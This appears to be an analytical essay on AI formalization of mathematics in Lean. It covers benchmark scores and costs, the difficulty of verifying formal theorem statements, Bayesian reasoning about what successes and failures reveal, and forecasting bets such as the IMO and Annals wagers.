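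An agent gets the relevant pages of the source, a locked file with the Lean statement and definitions, and a copy to edit. It can add definitions and lemmas to the copy, run Lean and search Mathlib, but it has no internet access. It must fill every gap marked `sorry`. Most tasks have only one, but the largest has 59. Afterward, the comparator and nanoda check the proof in a clean copy of the original files, so an agent gains nothing by altering the statement. These are the scores with a limit of $200 per task:

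| Model | Tasks solved (of 341) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% |

OpenAI released Sol on July 9 and Astra on September 3. Over those eight weeks, the number of tasks that OpenAI's best public model failed dropped from 140 to 60. The other eight models together solved only one task that Astra missed.

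DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored almost the same as Claude Fable 5 for much less money. Among the 129 tasks every model solved, DeepSeek was cheapest on 85, and Fable typically cost more than eight times as much as the cheapest model.

AI may still be able to do a task that it failed on a $200 budget. Of the 1,369 failed runs, 1,327 ended because the model gave up, and the other 42 because it ran out of money. The software rejected most early attempts to give up and told the agent to keep working. Astra received this instruction on 13 tasks and then solved 12 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 received it on 134 and solved none, so persistence helps only some models.

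Repeating a run made little difference, at least for the two models the team tested this on. Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each tried 72 tasks three times and got the same result every time on 69, so each model failed mostly the same tasks in every run.

### Missing theory and the field of mathematics

Scores varied widely by book. Every model solved at least 21 of the 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics, but Astra solved 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves, and no other model solved more than 7. Arnal and colleagues found little sign that individual models specialize, since the books that were hard for one were generally hard for the others. They attribute the difficulty mainly to how much theory a model has to build.

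The length of Astra's solutions supports this. The more code Astra needed for a task, the fewer models solved it, with a correlation of −0.84 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Models also solved an average of only 33% of the tasks with several gaps, compared with 66% of those with one gap.

However, it is hard to tell whether a proof is difficult to formalize because of its field or because Mathlib lacks the theory it needs, since Mathlib covers some fields much better than others. There is still reason to expect AI to have more trouble formalizing a new paper on elliptic curves than one in statistics, but this could change quickly once somebody builds the missing theory in a reusable form.

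Elliptic curves are also central to the proof of FLT. Fable 5 solved only 5 of the 27 tasks on them, yet agents proved FLT using a model that Anthropic compares to Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. The FLT agents worked dozens at a time for 11 days and shared their results, while each benchmark agent worked alone and started over on every task. The difference suggests that a larger effort can make up for much of the missing theory, but few papers would be worth the price.

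The benchmark also gives some evidence on whether good expositions matter. Arnal and colleagues ran two models with and without the textbook pages, at least one of them at a lower effort setting than for its main score. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the book and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. Neither difference is statistically significant. Opus needed the book's sequence of lemmas to formalize the Nagell–Lutz theorem, which restricts the points of finite order on an elliptic curve. On another task, the book led it into a dead end that it avoided without it.

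This only partly weakens the argument that FLT was easy because its literature was so good. Arnal and colleagues think the models had already learned most of the mathematics. That is likely for standard lecture notes and for FLT, but much less likely for an obscure paper with an original method.

### Are definitions still the bottleneck?

Before the summer of 2026, many people expected missing definitions to hold AI back. In his post *Accelerating mathematics*, Buzzard argued that Lean's usefulness was limited because Mathlib lacked "literally hundreds" of the definitions in modern mathematics. In an April preprint, Min, He and colleagues (2026) wrote that in fields without a library, the main work was to construct the missing theory.

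Arnal and colleagues' results support the second claim more than the first. Astra's typical successful solution used 3 new definitions and 20 new lemmas. Building theory is still most of the work, but that theory is mostly lemmas, which Lean can check. These figures cover only the tasks Astra solved, so the 60 it failed may well have needed more definitions.

AutoformBench supplies the definitions in its theorem statements, and *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) points out that most benchmarks do the same. The paper introduces ReuseBench, in which a system has to formalize a theory from its basic definitions up, using them to state increasingly advanced results. ReuseBench covers only eight theories so far.

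AI can now write most of the definitions it needs inside a proof. The definitions in the theorem's statement are still a bottleneck, because a person has to check them against the paper.

### The Annals Challenge

Buzzard's team ran into this problem when it tried to state recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, published on August 13, presented 50 theorems stated in Lean without proofs, covering about 20% of the papers the journal had published since 2020. The team's postdocs first had to write many new definitions and get them into Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes the grant behind the work and gives its eventual aim as hundreds of statements from top journals.

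The post calls for other people to state more of the theorems and describes getting anywhere near 100% as a "formidable challenge". The main theorem of an *Annals* paper may involve something like a Fukaya category, a structure from geometry that takes a lot of theory even to define.

AI has already proved some of the theorems that people managed to state. By November, Lean's public leaderboard credited Axiom's system with 264 solved problems. At least seven came from the Annals Challenge, including a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in time proportional to n log n. But the leaderboard is a selective sample. Lean's *Problems* explains that the organizers chose problems whose statements mostly use definitions already in Mathlib, and participants decide which solutions to submit.

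One of the 50 statements shows why checking a statement can be harder than checking a proof. It is the Lean version of a 2024 theorem from *The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false*. An Apollonian circle packing is built from four circles that all touch one another, by repeatedly filling each gap with the largest circle that fits. A circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius, with a minus sign for an outer circle that contains the rest. If the first four curvatures are −3, 5, 8 and 8, all the later ones are whole numbers too. The theorem is that none of these curvatures is a perfect square.

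The Lean statement, that no square belongs to `curvatureSet` for these four numbers, takes one line. Its meaning depends on how `curvatureSet` is defined. If the definition mistakenly included only the four starting numbers, an AI could prove the statement at once, because none of −3, 5, 8 and 8 is a square, and every checker would rightly accept the proof. Only a person who read the definition and knew what the packing should contain would see that the proof did not establish the intended theorem.

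Researchers are also trying to automate this comparison. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) addresses how to test whether a generated statement means the same as the intended theorem. In his February talk *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, the mathematician and DARPA program manager Patrick Shafto put this problem first among four obstacles to large-scale autoformalization. The problem is a practical one, since Avigad and colleagues found that many of the written and formal versions in OpenAI's October release differ "in subtle or significant ways".

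### How to measure a general ability

To measure how often AI can formalize published proofs, somebody other than the developers should draw papers at random from all fields of mathematics, before any system has tried them. If a system formalized 90 of 100 such papers, its true success rate would probably be between 83% and 94%. Results on famous theorems that companies chose themselves can't support such an estimate.

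The sample must also include papers whose theorems nobody has yet stated in Lean. In August, a system that could prove all 50 statements in the Annals Challenge but could not handle any of the journal's other papers would have scored 100% on the challenge and about 20% on the journal as a whole.

For each paper, an expert in the subject should confirm that the Lean statement matches the main theorem, including every definition it uses. This is probably the most expensive part, because it takes people who know both Lean and the field. An AI could write the statements, but it should not be the only one to check them.

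The runs in Arnal and colleagues' main test cost $125,606 in total and produced 1,700 proofs, or about $74 per proof including failed attempts. Counting only the successful runs gives $28 per proof. Attempts at the 59 tasks that no model solved cost almost $30,000.

Outside benchmarks, even counts of unfinished projects are rare. In early September, Prove2Me's website listed 128 projects, of which 101 (79%) were complete. However, users proposed the projects themselves, and some of the other 27 may have been new.

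A fair test would also need a rule for papers that turn out to be wrong. A system that proves a published lemma false has not formalized the paper, but counting this as an ordinary failure would penalize the system for finding a real error. The results should list such cases separately, along with any where the system repaired the argument using a different method.

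## What would it have meant if AI had failed to finish?

If Fermat's Last Theorem had still lacked a complete formal proof at the end of 2029, forecasters would have learned much less about AI than they did from Claude's success, which showed that at least one system could do the job. The proof might have been missing only because nobody had made a serious attempt.

### How a capable AI could have missed the deadline

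Lack of money is the most obvious reason AI might have failed to finish. Buzzard's grant pays only for reducing the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s, so the full proof had no budget, and mathematicians who already believed the theorem had little reason to raise the money. Earlier AI formalization projects used up to tens of thousands of agents and had five-figure budgets, according to Chen and colleagues, and each ran on a single organization's computers. Few organizations could pay for a much larger project, and those that could might have preferred to spend the money on famous open problems.

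A poor harness could have had the same effect. Claude's attempts failed until Anthropic changed how its agents worked together. If the company had given up before making that change and said nothing, outsiders could not have known it had tried.

A forecast question can also resolve NO after a success, as Manifold's 2026 question almost certainly will because it requires a merge into Mathlib.

Finally, an AI might have failed because the published proof had a gap. Wiles's argument had one in the summer of 1993, so an AI that tried to formalize it then would have gotten stuck. Anthropic recounts that Wiles was close to abandoning the project when he realized that an approach he had discarded could fix the gap. An AI's failure to find that fix would have been very weak evidence about its ability to formalize correct proofs. By 2026 a serious gap in the proof of FLT was very unlikely, but it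 is a real possibility in a paper that only a few people have read closely.

### Failures that would have counted

Suppose instead that three companies had each spent millions of dollars on FLT, using different models and harnesses, and all their agents had stopped at the same definition. Neither a lack of money nor one badly designed harness could have explained that failure. It would have been strong evidence for Buzzard's view in April that definitions were the real obstacle, especially if newer models kept stopping at the same place.

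AI could plausibly have gotten stuck on the theory of automorphic forms. Buzzard and his collaborators spent most of 2025 on a theorem showing only that one space of these forms has finite dimension.

Claude's agents faced a similar problem on August 11, while working toward the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had argued that an operator was compact, a technical condition, and then noticed that it could prove a space of functions was finite-dimensional without that condition by using an argument of the French mathematician Roger Godement. In this argument, the size of a function is the square root of the integral of its square over a region of volume V, and no function of size 1 in the space exceeds a constant C on that region. If the space contains n mutually perpendicular functions of size 1, their squares add up to at most C² at every point. Integrating over the region gives n ≤ C²V,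 so the dimension is finite.

Even a serious failure shows only the limits of the AI systems of the time. On August 10, while the FLT run was still under way, Anthropic (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Claude had instead proved that at least 67.2% of certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from an earlier bound of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

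That comment was fair as mathematics, since a bound of this kind can reach 100% and still allow exceptions, but it did not help predict what AI would do next. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge announced his and Claude's proof on November 20. This was within four months of the August failure, so anyone who expected a long wait because of that failure would have been wrong.

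### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much each outcome should change a forecaster's estimate. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI can formalize most published mathematics. Suppose also that a serious attempt at FLT has a 70% chance of finishing if this hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The second figure is above zero because a system might manage this one proof and fail on most others.

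After a success, the probability of the hypothesis is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.35 / 0.40 = 87.5%.

After a failed attempt, it is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

Under the assumptions so far, a failure is quite informative. Suppose instead that there is only a 40% chance that anyone makes a serious attempt. The proof then stays unfinished with probability 72% if the hypothesis is true (60% because nobody tries, plus 12% because an attempt fails) and 96% if it is false.

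| What the forecaster learns | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the hypothesis afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody finished the proof | 28% | 4% | 87.5% |
| There is no proof, and it is unclear whether anyone tried | 72% | 96% | 43% |
| Somebody tried and failed | 12% | 36% | 25% |
| Nobody tried | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Success is as strong evidence as before, but an unfinished proof lowers the probability by only seven points. Most of the information in a failure is lost if the people who failed don't report it.

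The 43% figure is based on the assumption that companies are equally likely to attempt the proof whether or not AI can complete it. In practice, they run small tests first and go ahead if the results look good. If the chance of an attempt is 60% when AI can complete the proof and 20% when it can't, an unfinished proof lowers the probability to 37%, because the lack of an attempt is then mild evidence that AI isn't capable.

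How much success would raise the probability depends heavily on the 10% chance that a system failing on most published mathematics would still formalize FLT. That chance might be higher, because FLT has an unusually good literature. If it were 30%, success would raise the probability to only 70%.

Failures before a success matter too. Anthropic says that "a number of" attempts failed first. If there were three and they were independent, they would lower the probability to 3.6%, and the later success would raise it to only 21%. But if all three failed because the agents couldn't keep track of the project, they should count as a single failure, which gives 70% after the success. The number of failures is therefore of limited use without knowing why they happened.

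### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16%.

Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's capabilities, from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would change neither probability. Yudkowsky did not set out his own updates in the same way.

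Yudkowsky and Christiano measured the stakes in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given the actual outcome. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did. Christiano stood to gain less because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would have fitted both their views almost equally well. The imbalance did not come from any doubt about whether companies would try.

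Christiano first suggested that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A commenter objected that this was far too much, since neither had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

The IMO Grand Challenge, which Yudkowsky and Christiano had in mind, required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the olympiad. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and applied his 16% estimate to technical ability alone. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores from experimental models. A Manifold market on the bet resolved YES, and Christiano confirmed the result. Under the open-source rule, the same scores could have counted as a failure.

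By the time it came, the medal provided little new information about AI's progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates the problems on a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Both companies' models solved the same five problems, rated 5 to 25, and no AI solved the sixth, rated 50. Google's models had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring and one rated 40 the year before. The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, where a success or a failure would have been most informative.

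The medal was still strong evidence against Christiano's 2022 forecast. How much a result should change someone's mind depends on what they already know. Someone who had read Sol's class field theory code in June had less to learn from Claude's proof of FLT than someone whose latest information was Buzzard's talk in April.

### The bet on *Annals* papers

In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet against the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu on whether AI could write top-quality research papers by March 2030. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750, odds at which Litt would break even if AI had a 25% chance. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives the terms:

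- The papers must be in number theory and as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025.
- The AI must do new research by itself, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- Each paper can use at most $100,000 of computing.
- Litt decides who has won.

Litt added that the AI must be able to do this repeatedly, although an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would also be enough. He intended to give Besiroglu the win in unclear cases.

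These terms are much better than those of most bets on AI, but Litt came to doubt that they measured what the two men had been arguing about, which was whether AI would be better than people at mathematical research in general. In an interview with Epoch AI, he called the bet "a very poor proxy" for this. He explained that some mathematicians write *Annals* papers more often and more cheaply than he does, yet he can prove things that they can't. AI could likewise meet the bet's terms and remain weak in large parts of mathematics.

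In February 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose his bet against AI's math skills. He conceded in early August, shortly after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems. No AI paper had yet met the bet's terms, but he thought one would very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said he had imagined that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. He now called that "definitely not true" and said the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

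Litt had money and a public position at stake, so his concession is good evidence of how quickly the models had improved. But the bet ended over three years before the deadline because the judge predicted the outcome, and anyone who uses it to score forecasts should record that.

### Designing a more informative milestone

A good milestone is named in advance. In a passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky argues that this made the Riemann hypothesis more informative than earlier results, where AI might have been solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. Forecasters had also named FLT years ahead, but nobody had promised to attempt it by a particular date.

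First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians, shows how to make failures visible. For the first round, the mathematicians chose ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave anyone, including AI companies, a week to prove them. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of an OpenAI model's proofs appeared correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's system, though experts disagreed about one of the six. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a second round. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems got a passing grade across four AI systems, so readers also know that three did not.

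A funder could have done something similar with FLT by announcing in 2024 that it would spend a fixed sum on an attempt in 2028, with the best model then available, and publish the result either way. This would have raised the chance of an attempt in the example from 40% to nearly 100%.

OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten solved problems, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it solved one in ten, each solution cost up to $20,000, counting the failed attempts. A trader raised the same issue about the *Annals* bet, asking whether the $100,000 was the average cost of a success or the limit on each of several thousand attempts. At $2,000 an attempt, the average cost of a success stays within $100,000 only if at least one attempt in 50 works. Without a published cost for the FLT attempts,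 nobody outside Anthropic could settle a bet with a cost limit.

Most people would call an AI autonomous if a person only told it to keep going, but not if a person supplied the main idea. A lot of real work falls between these cases. Alpöge's expertise played a major role in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it is doubtful whether that proof would have met Litt's condition. Publishing every message people send during a run would let others judge how autonomous the AI was.

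Forecasters could have asked separate questions about Mazur's theorem, Ribet's theorem, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and modularity lifting, each in the form FLT needs. With only a single question about the whole theorem, an attempt that proves three of the four counts the same as one that proves none. Once experts have agreed on how to state one of these theorems in Lean, a proof of it is as easy to check as a proof of FLT.

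The difference can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. In the worked example, suppose half of the failed attempts prove Mazur's theorem if the hypothesis is true, but only a tenth do if it is false. A failed attempt that proved Mazur's theorem would then raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%, and one that did not would lower it to about 16%.
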